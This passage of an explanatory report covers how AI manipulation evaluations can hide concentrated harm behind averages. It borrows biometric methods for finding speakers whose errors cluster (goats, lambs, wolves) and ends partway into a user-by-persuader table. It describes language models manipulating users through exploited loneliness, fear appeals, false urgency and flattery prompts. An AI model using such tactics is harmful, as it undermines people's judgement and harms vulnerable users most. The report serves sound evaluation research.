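# Which users does AI manipulation affect most? Measuring and reporting differences between people in language model evaluations

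## What manipulation tests measure, and when an average is enough

A manipulation evaluation tests how far an AI system can change what people believe or do by bypassing their judgement. Developers run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and some publish the results when they release a new model. Regulation is one reason to run the tests. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess. Universities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run closely related experiments on political persuasion.

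The main result of a manipulation test is usually an average over everyone who took part. An average shift of four points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved a little, or that most people did not move and a few moved a long way. For some kinds of harm this difference doesn't matter, but for others it determines whether anyone was harmed. Researchers in biometrics, who build systems to recognise people by voice, face or fingerprint, faced a similar problem in the 1990s and developed tests for whether errors are concentrated among particular people.

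### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through threats or other incentives that nobody could refuse. Persuasion includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information in a way that degrades the person's decision-making.

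Deception is manipulation that intentionally causes false beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats it as a special case because manipulation does not have to cause false beliefs. For example, a chatbot that exploits a user's loneliness to keep them from logging off is manipulating them, even if everything it says is true. Deception does not require false statements either, since carefully selected true statements can also mislead.

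Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. If the client starts running, nobody can tell which of the two caused it. Similarly, if a participant in an experiment changes their opinion after a conversation full of facts and guilt-tripping, the change can't be attributed to either one alone. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", even though the study is about manipulation. Strictly speaking, much of the evidence on manipulation by language models is evidence on persuasion.

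Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish propensity from efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. They measure it as the share of the model's responses that contain at least one of eight cues, such as appeals to fear, false promises or invented urgency. Efficacy is how far the model changes what people believe or do, compared with a baseline. In their experiments, with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict efficacy. An evaluator can measure propensity from transcripts alone, but measuring efficacy requires human participants, and the result may depend a good deal on who they are.

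### The standard experiment

Most measurements of efficacy follow one design. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used it to compare AI models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their studies of political attitudes used the following procedure.

1. A participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigned the participant at random to a persuader, human or AI, or to a control. The control was a chat with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic.
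3. The two sides exchanged text messages. In the first study the persuasive conversations had a median of six turns and lasted a median of 14 minutes.
4. The participant rated the same position again, and the researchers compared the mean rating of each group with the mean of the control group.

In the first study, randomly chosen members of the public moved people 4.7 points further than the control did. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the control, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

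The control matters because people's ratings change even without persuasion. People reconsider, misread the scale, or give a slightly different number the second time. The researchers subtract this change by comparing against a group that went through everything except the persuasion.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used the same basic design on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. They measured persuasion as the difference in mean opinion between the treatment and control groups. This difference was 8.6 points for one 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.8 for a 2025 version. Models persuaded more when researchers pushed them to include many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate, which illustrates how hard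 it can be to separate persuasion from manipulation.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), who pooled seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, sort the usual outcomes into attitudes, intentions and actual behaviour. The choice of outcome can change who appears to be affected. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the persuader that shifted attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. An exploratory analysis found that the attitude effects were concentrated among people who did not already support the cause, and the behavioural effects among people who did. A researcher who measured only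 attitudes would therefore have tended to miss the people whose behaviour changed.

### Two outcomes for every person

To say what an average leaves out, one first has to say what it is an average of. The usual framework is the one that the statistician Paul Holland, building on work by Donald Rubin, laid out in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Each person has two potential outcomes. Write $Y_i(1)$ for the rating that person $i$ would give after talking to the persuader, and $Y_i(0)$ for the rating the same person would give after the control conversation. The user-level effect is the difference:

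$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

Suppose a participant would end at 62 after the persuasive chat and at 55 after the neutral one. The user-level effect is the difference, 7 points. If the participant started at 50, the before-and-after change is 12 points, but 5 of those would have occurred with the neutral chat too. Before-and-after changes are therefore not user-level effects, although they are easily mistaken for them.

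Nobody can observe both numbers, because a participant who has the persuasive conversation cannot also have the neutral one at the same moment. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A larger sample or a better questionnaire would not make both numbers observable.

Holland describes two ways around it, and both need assumptions. One is to expose the same unit to each condition in turn. This works for a light switch, because it is reasonable to assume that the bulb behaves the same way from one minute to the next and that flicking the switch once does not change what happens the second time. These assumptions are harder to defend for people, because their opinions drift between sessions and hearing the case for a policy in one condition can affect how they respond in the next. In the 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42%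 of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained after a month.

The other way is to give up on the individual and estimate the mean. The average effect is the mean of the user-level effects, and the mean of a set of differences equals the difference between two means:

$$\bar{\tau} = \text{mean of } Y_i(1) - \text{mean of } Y_i(0)$$

Evaluators can estimate the two means on the right from different people. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so they can estimate one mean from the treated group and the other from the control group. They have good reason to report averages, because the standard design can estimate an average without further assumptions about how individuals respond.

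The average effect describes each individual only if everyone responds identically, which Holland calls the assumption of constant effect. Where effects vary a lot, he warns, the average "may be irrelevant" to the person one cares about, however precise the estimate. As a partial check, he suggests splitting the population into groups and estimating the average effect in each. If the averages differ, the effect is not constant, but matching averages don't prove that it is, because each group may contain the same mixture of people who were affected and people who were not.

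The experiment with the debaters shows how unevenly researchers apply this check. Hackenburg and colleagues worried that their averages might hide a few brilliant human persuaders, so they estimated a separate effect for each one. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the pooled figure for AI. They also divided the people being persuaded into 49 subgroups by demographic, political and psychological traits, and found a statistically significant AI advantage in 45 of them. This analysis is thorough by the standards of the field, but each subgroup result is still an average, and the study did not search for exceptionally persuadable individuals as it did for exceptional persuaders.

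Two other statistics are easily mistaken for information about individuals. Hölbling and colleagues report "substantial heterogeneity" in persuasive effects, with about 76% of the variation in results beyond what chance would explain. This is variation between studies, which used different models, topics and formats, so it doesn't show how much people in the same study differ. The second statistic is the percentage of people who act, which doesn't show how many people the conversation affected. For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition, the user-level effect can only be +1 (the conversation caused the signature), 0, or −1 (it put the person off signing). The average is the share of people in the +1 group minus the share in the −1 group. A rise of 19.7 points is equally consistent with 19.7% of people signing because of the conversation and nobody being put off, or with 24.7% signing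 because of it and 5% being put off.

### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models are each tested on 1,000 users. Model A moves every user by 4 points on a 100-point scale. Model B moves 50 users by 80 points and doesn't move the other 950. Both models move users by a total of 4,000 points, so both have an average effect of 4 points. If harm begins at a shift of 50 points, model A harms nobody and model B harms 50 people.

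| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| User-level effects | 4 points for all 1,000 users | 0 for 950 users, 80 for 50 users |
| Average effect | 4 | 4 |
| Spread of user-level effects | 0 | 17.4 |
| Tail mean (most affected 5%) | 4 | 80 |
| Users harmed, if harm begins at 50 points | 0 | 50 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the true effects on individual users, and the tail mean is the average effect among the most affected share of them. Either figure would distinguish the two models. The average is 4 for both, and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise.

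The example is extreme, since only users who start at 20 or below can move up by 80 points. An analyst who plotted the raw ratings for model B would probably notice an odd cluster near the top of the scale. A milder model C, which moves 100 users by 40 points and doesn't move the other 900, also has an average effect of 4 points, but its effects would be much harder to spot among ordinary differences of opinion.

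### When the average is enough

Whether this matters depends on how harm relates to the size of the shift. If harm is proportional to the shift, so that a 20-point shift is exactly five times as bad as a 4-point shift, total harm is the average shift times the number of users, times a constant. In that case, Models A and B do equal harm, and an evaluator can calculate the total from the average without knowing how the shifts vary between users.

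Real cases come close to this. In Holland's example, a state education director choosing one reading programme for every first-grader wants the highest average score across the state. A campaign seeking votes in a single electorate is in a similar position, provided someone measures votes directly, because the average effect on voting gives the net gain in votes, whoever casts them. Akbulut and colleagues similarly note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. But when harm is proportional to the shift, opposite shifts cancel. If a model pushes half its users 20 points towards a false belief and the other half 20 points away from it, the average is zero. Zero is the right summary only if the second group's gain makes up for the first group's loss.

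An average is no longer enough when harm has a threshold. Many worrying outcomes have one, since a user either sends the money or keeps it, and either stops taking a medicine or continues. The law sometimes sets a threshold too. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The level of the threshold matters just as much. If harm begins at 50 points, only model B is dangerous. If it begins at 3 points, model A harms all 1,000 users and model B still harms only 50.

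Harm can also rise faster than the shift without any sharp threshold. Let the harm to each person be the square of their shift. Model A then does 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units of harm, and model B does 50 × 6,400 = 320,000, twenty times as much. In general, total harm under this rule is

$$N \times (\text{average}^2 + \text{spread}^2)$$

where $N$ is the number of users, so for a given average any increase in spread makes things worse. The reverse holds if harm levels off as the shift grows. With harm equal to the square root of the shift, model A scores 2,000 and model B about 447. Concentrated effects are worse under some assumptions about harm and better under others, and someone has to defend the assumption before drawing a conclusion from the spread.

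Finally, it can matter who bears the harm. Suppose each point of movement costs person $i$ an amount $w_i$, which is large for someone deciding what to do with their life savings and small for someone with nothing riding on the conversation. Total harm becomes

$$\sum_i w_i \tau_i = N \times \left(\bar{w}\,\bar{\tau} + \text{Cov}(w, \tau)\right)$$

The covariance term measures whether the people manipulation affects most also have the most to lose. If effect and stake are unrelated, the term is zero, and multiplying the average effect by the average stake gives the right total. If people with more at stake are also affected more, this calculation understates the harm. Even when two models do equal total harm, many people would object more strongly to the one that mainly harms children or people in a mental health crisis. Similarly, Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair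 Commercial Practices Directive* bases its test on a sales practice's likely effect on the "average consumer", but makes separate provision for practices likely to distort only the behaviour of a clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable group.

### Susceptibility, exposure and vulnerability

"Vulnerable" can refer to several things that a test needs to distinguish. Susceptibility is how strongly a person responds to a given influence attempt. Exposure is how often that person meets such attempts in ordinary use. Vulnerability is the person's risk of harm, which depends on susceptibility, exposure and how much is at stake. A very suggestible person who never uses a chatbot faces little direct risk from one, so someone only mildly suggestible who asks a chatbot about their pension every evening may be in more danger.

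In the standard experiment, researchers pay everyone to sit through a conversation. Exposure is therefore nearly constant, and any differences in effect reflect susceptibility to that persuader on that topic. Outside the laboratory, exposure may matter more than susceptibility. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect, from their petition experiments, that engagement is the main bottleneck. Researchers can measure exposure separately. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) estimated it from how often a participant's earlier conversations would have given the model an opening to raise its topic.

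The same model output can carry different risks for different users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. When the rater had no information about the user, the advice scored about 5, or "safe". When the rater had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, with compounding problems such as debt, isolation or chronic illness, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The exact scores deserve little weight, because the profiles were hypothetical, the researchers had not formally validated the rater's scores against human experts, and the study concerned ordinary advice, not manipulation. But the researchers' explanation, that a rater without context defaults to an implicit "average user", applies equally to a manipulation test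 that reports only a mean.

### Four premises

The argument that evaluators should report differences between people, and not just the average effect, depends on four claims. Any one of them could be false even if the other three are true.

1. **Averages can hide concentrated harm.** Models A and B establish that this is possible. Whether any real model resembles B is a question for data.
2. **People differ stably.** The 50 users whom model B moves by 80 points have to be roughly the same 50 next week, or on another topic. If chance picks a fresh 50 each time, severe effects still occur at a rate worth knowing, but there is no vulnerable group to find or protect.
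3. **The differences can be measured.** Evaluators must be able to tell real variation in user-level effects from noise in the ratings, with sample sizes they can afford and without ever seeing both of a person's potential outcomes.
4. **Reporting them would change decisions.** A developer or regulator who saw the spread or the tail mean would have to act differently from one who saw only the average, for instance by delaying a release or adding a safeguard for a particular group.

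## How biometrics tests whether errors fall on particular people

By the 1990s, researchers building voice recognition systems to identify people had long believed that a few speakers caused many of the errors. They called the speakers their systems handled well "sheep" and the others "goats", but few had studied the difference systematically. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) tested this belief by framing null hypotheses and checking them against results from the 1998 speaker recognition evaluation of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

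### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Speaker verification is the task of deciding whether a recording comes from a particular person. Suppose a bank uses it on the phone. Each customer first records some speech, which the system uses to build a model of their voice. When a caller later claims to be that customer, the system scores how well the caller's speech matches the model. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the system accepts the claim.

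The system can make two kinds of error. A miss is the rejection of the true speaker, and a false alarm is the acceptance of somebody else. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. Researchers often quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds are equally common. NIST also uses a weighted cost. In its 2008 evaluation, according to Stoll (2011), in *Finding Difficult Speakers in Automatic Speaker Recognition*, a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm, and the formula assumed that 1% of claims were true:

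$$\text{cost} = 10 \times 0.01 \times P(\text{miss}) + 1 \times 0.99 \times P(\text{false alarm})$$

Both measures are averages over the speakers in the test, so they can change greatly with the choice of speakers. Doddington and colleagues cite an analysis of NIST's 1997 data in which the false alarm rate varied by a factor of nine between random selections of speakers, with the miss rate held fixed. A developer could, for example, have reported 1% or 9% for the same system, depending on the sample. Small samples vary by chance even when all speakers are equally difficult, so the ninefold range is a good reason to test for differences between speakers but doesn't show that they exist.

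### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Doddington and colleagues defined four types of speaker:

- **Sheep** are the default. They make up most of the population, and systems work well for them.
- **Goats** are unusually hard to recognise and account for a disproportionate share of misses.
- **Lambs** are unusually easy to imitate. A system is exceptionally likely to accept a randomly chosen other person as a lamb.
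- **Wolves** are unusually good at imitating others. A system is exceptionally likely to accept their speech as somebody else's.

"Imitate" is a little misleading here. The recordings were ordinary telephone conversations, so a wolf is just someone whose normal voice scores well against other people's models. (Among users of language models, the rough counterpart of a lamb is a person whom many persuaders can move, and a wolf corresponds to a persuader that can move many people.)

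Here are invented scores for four speakers. Each row is the person speaking, and each column is the model the system compares them with.

| Speaker | Ana's model | Beth's model | Cora's model | Dina's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **0.80** | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Beth | 0.12 | **0.35** | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Cora | 0.08 | 0.11 | **0.82** | 0.10 |
| Dina | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.54 | **0.79** |

The scores on the diagonal, in bold, are genuine scores, which compare people with their own models. The others are impostor scores. Beth is a goat, because her genuine score is low. Cora is a lamb, because everyone scores fairly well against her model. Dina is a wolf, because she scores fairly well against everyone else's. With a threshold of 0.5, the system rejects Beth's claim to be herself and accepts Dina's claim to be Cora.

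To state the hypotheses, write $S(i,j,k)$ for the score when the system compares recording $i$ of speaker $j$ with the model of speaker $k$. Each pair of speakers has a distribution of such scores, $f(\cdot \mid j,k)$. There is one null hypothesis for each kind of problem speaker:

- **No goats:** the distribution of genuine scores, $f(\cdot \mid k,k)$, does not depend on $k$. Everyone is equally easy to recognise.
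- **No lambs:** for $j \neq k$, the distribution $f(\cdot \mid j,k)$ does not depend on the model $k$. A given speaker is equally likely to pass as anyone else.
- **No wolves:** for $j \neq k$, the distribution $f(\cdot \mid j,k)$ does not depend on the speaker $j$. Everyone is equally likely to pass as a given person.

### The data and the three tests

NIST's 1998 evaluation covered 500 speakers, half of them women, and systems from 12 sites. Doddington and colleagues used only part of it, because differences in equipment can look like differences between people. They kept the female speakers, models built from two recording sessions, and 30-second test recordings from a different phone number than the training speech. They also required every recording to come from an electret microphone. This left 535 same-speaker trials from 154 speakers.

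The researchers needed many more comparisons to study the lambs and wolves. The official evaluation had scored each test recording against only ten models, which gave 4,763 different-speaker trials. They therefore reran one system, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, scoring every recording against every model, and obtained 399,462 different-speaker trials involving 240 speakers. The main results describe only that system, but the researchers expected them to hold more widely because most sites used similar systems.

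For the goats, they plotted each speaker's average genuine score and the limits within which 95% of these averages should fall if all speakers were alike. For the wolves, they did the same with the highest score that each recording achieved against anyone else's model. For the lambs, they plotted each model's highest impostor score alongside the true speaker's scores. After making these plots, they ran three formal tests.

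**The F-test** compares the variation between speakers with the variation within each speaker's own scores. For $K$ speakers with $N$ scores in total, where speaker $k$ has $n_k$ scores with mean $\bar{S}_k$ and the overall mean is $\bar{S}$, the statistic is

$$F = \frac{\sum_k n_k (\bar{S}_k - \bar{S})^2 / (K-1)}{\sum_k \sum_i (S_{ik} - \bar{S}_k)^2 / (N-K)}$$

If speakers don't differ, the speaker means vary only because each one averages a limited number of noisy scores, and $F$ is close to 1. A much larger value is evidence that speakers differ. The test assumes that scores are normally distributed, and whether they are depends on the system.

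**The Kruskal-Wallis test** avoids that assumption by using ranks. The analyst ranks all the scores together, from lowest to highest, and adds up the ranks for each speaker. Suppose two speakers have three scores each, and all of the first speaker's scores are lower than all of the second's. Their rank sums are 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. If the speakers did not differ, the expected sum would be 10.5 for each. With so few scores, a split this extreme would occur by chance one time in ten, so the test needs several recordings per person. Doddington and colleagues applied it to the 39 speakers who had at least five recordings.

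**The Durbin test** is meant to separate the contributions of the two people who determine each impostor score, a problem that arises only for lambs and wolves. In the invented table, the average impostor score is 0.20 against Ana's model and 0.10 against Dina's. Ana seems twice as easy to imitate only because Dina, the wolf, counts as an impostor against Ana's model and never against her own. Without Dina's row, the two averages would be identical.

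The Durbin test avoids this problem by ranking within rows. For each speaker, the analyst ranks the other people's models from lowest to highest score, and then adds up each model's ranks across speakers. Cora's model gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, the highest possible sum, and the other three models get 5 each. The wolf test instead ranks the speakers within each column, and Dina gets 9. Because the diagonal is blank, this is an incomplete block design. The Durbin test is a version of the older Friedman test that allows for such designs.

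### What they found

The tests rejected all three null hypotheses at the 0.01 significance level. For goats, both the F-test and the Kruskal-Wallis test rejected the hypothesis that speakers are equally recognisable. Goats had lower genuine scores on average, but the variance of genuine scores was consistent with being the same for everyone. All three tests supported the existence of lambs, although the plot showed no separate group of them. More speakers had unusually high impostor scores than expected by chance, and the Durbin test confirmed that some people were more wolf-like than others.

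The rankings for lambs and wolves correlated at about 0.26, so people who were easy to imitate were slightly more likely to pass as others. Among the 39 speakers in the goat test, being a goat appeared unrelated to being a lamb or a wolf.

Doddington and colleagues also counted errors. With the system set to a 10% false alarm rate and a 1% miss rate, the most goat-like 25% of speakers accounted for 75% of the misses. This is weaker evidence than the tests, because a quarter of the 39 speakers is only about ten people and there must have been very few misses. The other 115 speakers each contributed at least one of the 535 same-speaker trials, so the 39 contributed at most 420, and a 1% miss rate on 420 trials is about four misses. The ranking also used the same scores as the error count. Even if all speakers were alike, those who happened to get low scores would rank as goats and would also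 have most of the misses.

Stoll later found that errors were less concentrated in newer data, which included microphone recordings as well as phone calls. In that data, 15% to 25% of speakers caused 50% of the misses, and false alarms were similarly concentrated. Lamb-like and wolf-like behaviour were again correlated.

Rejecting the hypothesis that all speakers are the same doesn't prove that they fall into distinct classes, which Doddington and colleagues thought "quite unlikely". They considered it more probable that people vary along a continuum, with some more goatish than others. They also warned that the differences might not come from the speakers themselves. If certain people tended to use certain types of phone, for example, errors caused by a bad phone would appear to be caused by the speaker's voice.

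A significant result also doesn't measure how large the differences are, because with 399,462 trials even small differences between speakers would be significant. A better measure of size is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than between recordings of the same person. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), which argues against treating voices as unique imprints, applies the same reasoning to individual features of speech. A feature is useful only if the differences between speakers are large relative to how much each speaker varies from one occasion to the next.

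### Doves, chameleons, phantoms and worms

The 1998 tests examined genuine scores and impostor scores separately. In 2010 Neil Yager and Ted Dunstone proposed a scheme that combines them, with four new animals:

| | Low impostor scores | High impostor scores |
|---|---|---|
| **High genuine scores** | Doves | Chameleons |
| **Low genuine scores** | Phantoms | Worms |

Doves are the ideal users, because they match themselves and nobody else. Chameleons match everyone, so they cause few misses but many false alarms. Phantoms match nobody, including themselves. Worms are the worst case, because they match themselves poorly and other people well.

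Alexander, Forth and colleagues, in *Zooplots for Speaker Recognition with Tall and Fat Animals*, describe how to draw the chart that goes with the scheme, called a zoo plot:

1. Choose a group of speakers who represent one recording condition.
2. Take recordings of each speaker from different occasions, some for training and some for testing, and ideally more than one of each.
3. For each speaker, average the scores from comparing their training recordings with their own test recordings. This is the average genuine score.
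4. Average the scores from comparing the same training recordings with other people's test recordings. This is the average impostor score.
5. Plot each speaker as a point, with one average on each axis, and mark the top and bottom quarter on both axes. Speakers in the four corners get the animal labels.

The plot can show a pattern that an overall error rate would hide, such as a cluster of worms who all speak the same language. Alexander and colleagues also draw each speaker as taller or fatter depending on how much their scores vary. They consider high variability a sign of an underlying problem, whichever animal the speaker is classed as.

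However, the labels are relative, so there is always a bottom quarter, even in a system that makes no errors. If people's genuine and impostor scores were unrelated, about one person in 16 (a quarter of a quarter) would still land in each corner. Finding a few worms is therefore no evidence that worms are a real type. An analyst has to check whether a corner holds more people than expected by chance, and then whether the same people land in it again.

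Other studies use different cutoffs. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) labels the most extreme 2.5% of people, which gave 15 wolves or lambs among 568 people in a set of face images. It treats wolves and lambs as one group because its matcher gives the same score for comparing A with B as for comparing B with A. Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc point out in *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) that with a symmetric matcher like this, it's impossible to say who is impersonating whom.

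### Do the same people stay goats?

To establish that people differ stably, a study has to show that the same people are difficult again when the recordings, the algorithm or the circumstances change. A significant test on one set of recordings isn't enough. In *Biometric zoos*, Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011) ask whether someone who is a goat for algorithm A on dataset X is also a goat for algorithm B on dataset Y. Many studies could not answer this because they had only one algorithm and one dataset. For example, in *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie*, Wittman and colleagues found goats, lambs and wolves in face images, but noted that they had used one set of images and one matching algorithm.

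The results for irises are discouraging. In *On the consistency of the biometric menagerie for irises and iris matchers*, Paone and Flynn (2011) ran three recognition algorithms on the same images and compared the labels. A third of the people were "weak" users according to only one of the three. For a quarter of the people, one eye was labelled weak and the other was not. Paone and Flynn concluded that the labels are reliable only if an operator always uses the same algorithm and keeps the two eyes in separate datasets.

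Popescu-Bodorin and colleagues go further and call the whole menagerie fuzzy and inconsistent. They ran 12 iris recognition tests, combining two ways of encoding the image, three code sizes and two decision rules. Which people counted as wolves or goats depended on these settings. When they let the system answer "undecidable" for every score in the range where genuine and impostor scores overlapped, there were no goats or wolves. They also found the definition of a wolf ambiguous. Suppose one person has a single stored image that falsely matches six others, and another person has three stored images that each falsely match two. Both people cause six false matches, and only a convention can settle which of them is a wolf.

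These are good objections to the labels, but they don't show that everyone is equally difficult. Popescu-Bodorin and colleagues suggest that false matches may be like minor lottery prizes, which go by chance to people with nothing in common. The 1998 tests examined whether errors are distributed like this, and for voices they were not. Labels also exaggerate instability, because a person just inside the worst quarter can drop out of it after a tiny change in score.

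Rankings are less sensitive to this, and recent forensic research has found that they persist fairly well across systems. Harrington, Hughes and Harrison (2025), in *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*, tested 48 male British speakers on four kinds of system, from the methods of the early 2000s to a recent neural network. The equal error rate fell from 44.5% for the oldest system to 3.0% for the third, and was 7.0% for the newest. For each system, the researchers also ranked the speakers by how well it could distinguish each one from everyone else. The correlations between the rankings of successive systems were 0.66, 0.48 and 0.80, so people who were difficult for one system tended to be difficult for the next.

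This still doesn't show that the cause lies in the person, because all four systems used the same recordings. The third system distinguished 38 of the 48 speakers perfectly. Harrington and colleagues investigated the other ten and found that eight had one bad recording out of three. A single bad recording affects two of the three possible comparisons between a speaker's own recordings, which is enough to make that speaker look like a goat. The bad recordings differed from the others in various combinations of background noise, distance from the microphone, vocal effort and voice quality.

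NIST found a similar confusion in fingerprinting. A small percentage of prints may be hard to match, but it doesn't follow that the same percentage of people are. *The Myth of the Goats* (Hicklin, Watson and Ulery, 2005) therefore rejects the claim, often made in the field, that about 2% of the population cannot give usable fingerprints. If 2% of prints failed purely at random, only one person in 2,500 would fail twice in a row. Telling difficult people from difficult prints requires several prints from each person.

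The way someone speaks on a particular day matters too. Hughes, Wormald and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic speaker recognition with variation across vocal conditions*, recorded six phoneticians reading the same text in 17 ways, including whispering, with a pinched nose and in a high pitch. The system did very well when both recordings used the same way of speaking, though somewhat less well for whispering. Some mismatches caused serious errors, and the same mismatch affected some speakers more than others. The speaker with the worst result for high pitch had raised his larynx as well as tightening his vocal folds, which changed the sound of his voice much more than tightening alone.

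False alarms can also depend on which two people are being compared. Two of the ten imperfectly distinguished speakers in the study by Harrington and colleagues had no bad recording, and almost all of their problem comparisons were with one other man each. In *The Effect of Target/Non-Target Age Difference on Speaker Recognition Performance*, Doddington found that false alarms become less likely as the age gap between two speakers grows, by a factor of ten for gaps of forty years or more in some conditions. In *Hunting for Wolves in Speaker Recognition*, Stoll and Doddington (2010) tried to predict which pairs would be confusable across 33 systems. For the 1% of pairs whose voices were most alike on their best measure, the false alarm rate was on average 163% higher than for all pairs. Some speakers turned up repeatedly in difficult pairs, as one would expect if lambs and wolves exist, but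 the systems did not treat the same speakers consistently.

The evidence for stable individual differences in biometrics is therefore mixed. Difficulty carries over between systems to a fair degree, at least for voices, but much of it comes from the recording or the pair of speakers. The animal labels are too unstable to treat as facts about people.

### Correcting for individual differences

Biometrics researchers were adjusting scores for individual users even before the 1998 study. The idea is to put everyone's scores on a common scale so that one threshold works for all. Poh, Bengio and Ross (2006), in *Revisiting Doddington's Zoo*, compare several methods. One of them, called Z-norm, uses only impostor scores. If $y$ is the score for someone claiming to be user $j$, and $\mu^I_j$ and $\sigma^I_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of impostor scores against that user's model, the new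 score is

$$y^Z = \frac{y - \mu^I_j}{\sigma^I_j}$$

A simpler version, the Z-shift, subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Both methods mainly help lambs. In the invented table, the average impostor score against Cora's model is 0.47. Subtracting it reduces Dina's score as Cora from 0.54 to 0.07, so Dina no longer looks like a good match. But subtraction alone doesn't solve the problem for Beth, the goat, because her genuine score becomes 0.35 − 0.17 = 0.18, which is still lower than the 0.20 that Dina now gets as Ana.

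The method that Poh and colleagues favour, a variant of F-norm, also uses genuine scores. Write $\mu^C_j$ for the user's own mean genuine score and $\mu^C$ for the mean over all users:

$$y^F = \frac{y - \mu^I_j}{\gamma \mu^C_j + (1-\gamma)\mu^C - \mu^I_j}$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to trust the user's own genuine scores. With $\gamma = 0.5$, Beth's genuine score in the table becomes 0.51, and the highest impostor score is 0.37. A single threshold of 0.45 then accepts all four speakers and rejects every impostor. No threshold could do that with the original scores, because it would have had to accept Beth at 0.35 and reject Dina at 0.54.

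The example isn't a fair test of the correction, because it uses the same scores to calculate and check it. In practice, the statistics have to hold for new recordings, and the system usually has very few genuine recordings to learn from. Earlier user-specific methods needed at least six to ten genuine samples from each user, according to Poh and Bengio (2005), who developed a method that needs only two.

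Poh and colleagues tested which statistics were stable, using 13 face and voice systems and 200 users, with only two or three genuine scores per user for training. They compared each user's statistics on one set of scores with those on another set, which included different impostors. The impostor statistics were the most stable. A user's mean genuine score was still informative, but the standard deviation of the genuine scores was almost useless, with a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two sets. An index that combined all four statistics into a separate error estimate for each user was too noisy to predict performance on new data. This is why the formula gives only partial weight to a user's own mean. When genuine scores were scarce, a $\gamma$ of about 0.5 was close to the best.

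Another option is to adjust the threshold for an individual or a group, which Alexander and colleagues suggest as a use for zoo plots. Stoll trained a classifier to identify difficult speakers in advance from measurements of their speech. It found more than 80% of the speakers likely to pass as others, and more than 80% of those it flagged were flagged correctly. Both figures were above 70% for speakers who are hard to recognise. *Exploring individual speaker characteristics within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system* (2024) discusses a similar quality score that would flag problem voices before a comparison.

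Forensic scientists have a particular reason to study individual speakers, because a court wants to know how well a system works for the voices in its case. Analysing errors speaker by speaker has begun to spread to other speech technology. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) analysed transcription errors separately for 13 men with non-standard British accents, and traced the unusual results to combinations of hesitation and imprecise articulation.

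Benchmarks have changed less. Doddington and colleagues asked for future evaluations to measure how robust a system is to differences between speakers. Harrington and colleagues complain that, 27 years later, researchers still judge progress mainly by overall error rates on standard datasets and adopt each new method without asking why it works better for some people than for others. Some recent benchmarks do report results by group or condition. *OpenSVBench* (2026) reports results for 18 speaker verification systems by scenario, and the average equal error rate in its accent and dialect tests was 24.76%, the second worst of any group.

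## Applying the biometric analysis to users and persuasive models

Doddington's team could study individual speakers because they had many scores for each one, arranged in a table of speakers against voice models. The equivalent table for persuasion has a row for each user and a column for each persuader, and each cell holds that persuader's effect on that user.

### The user-by-persuader table

In this invented example, the three persuaders are one model with three different system prompts. One prompt tells it to argue from facts, one to flatter the user and one to create a sense of urgency. The effects are in points on a 100-point scale.

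| User | Facts | Flattery | Urgency | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi | 13 | 11 | 18 | **14** |
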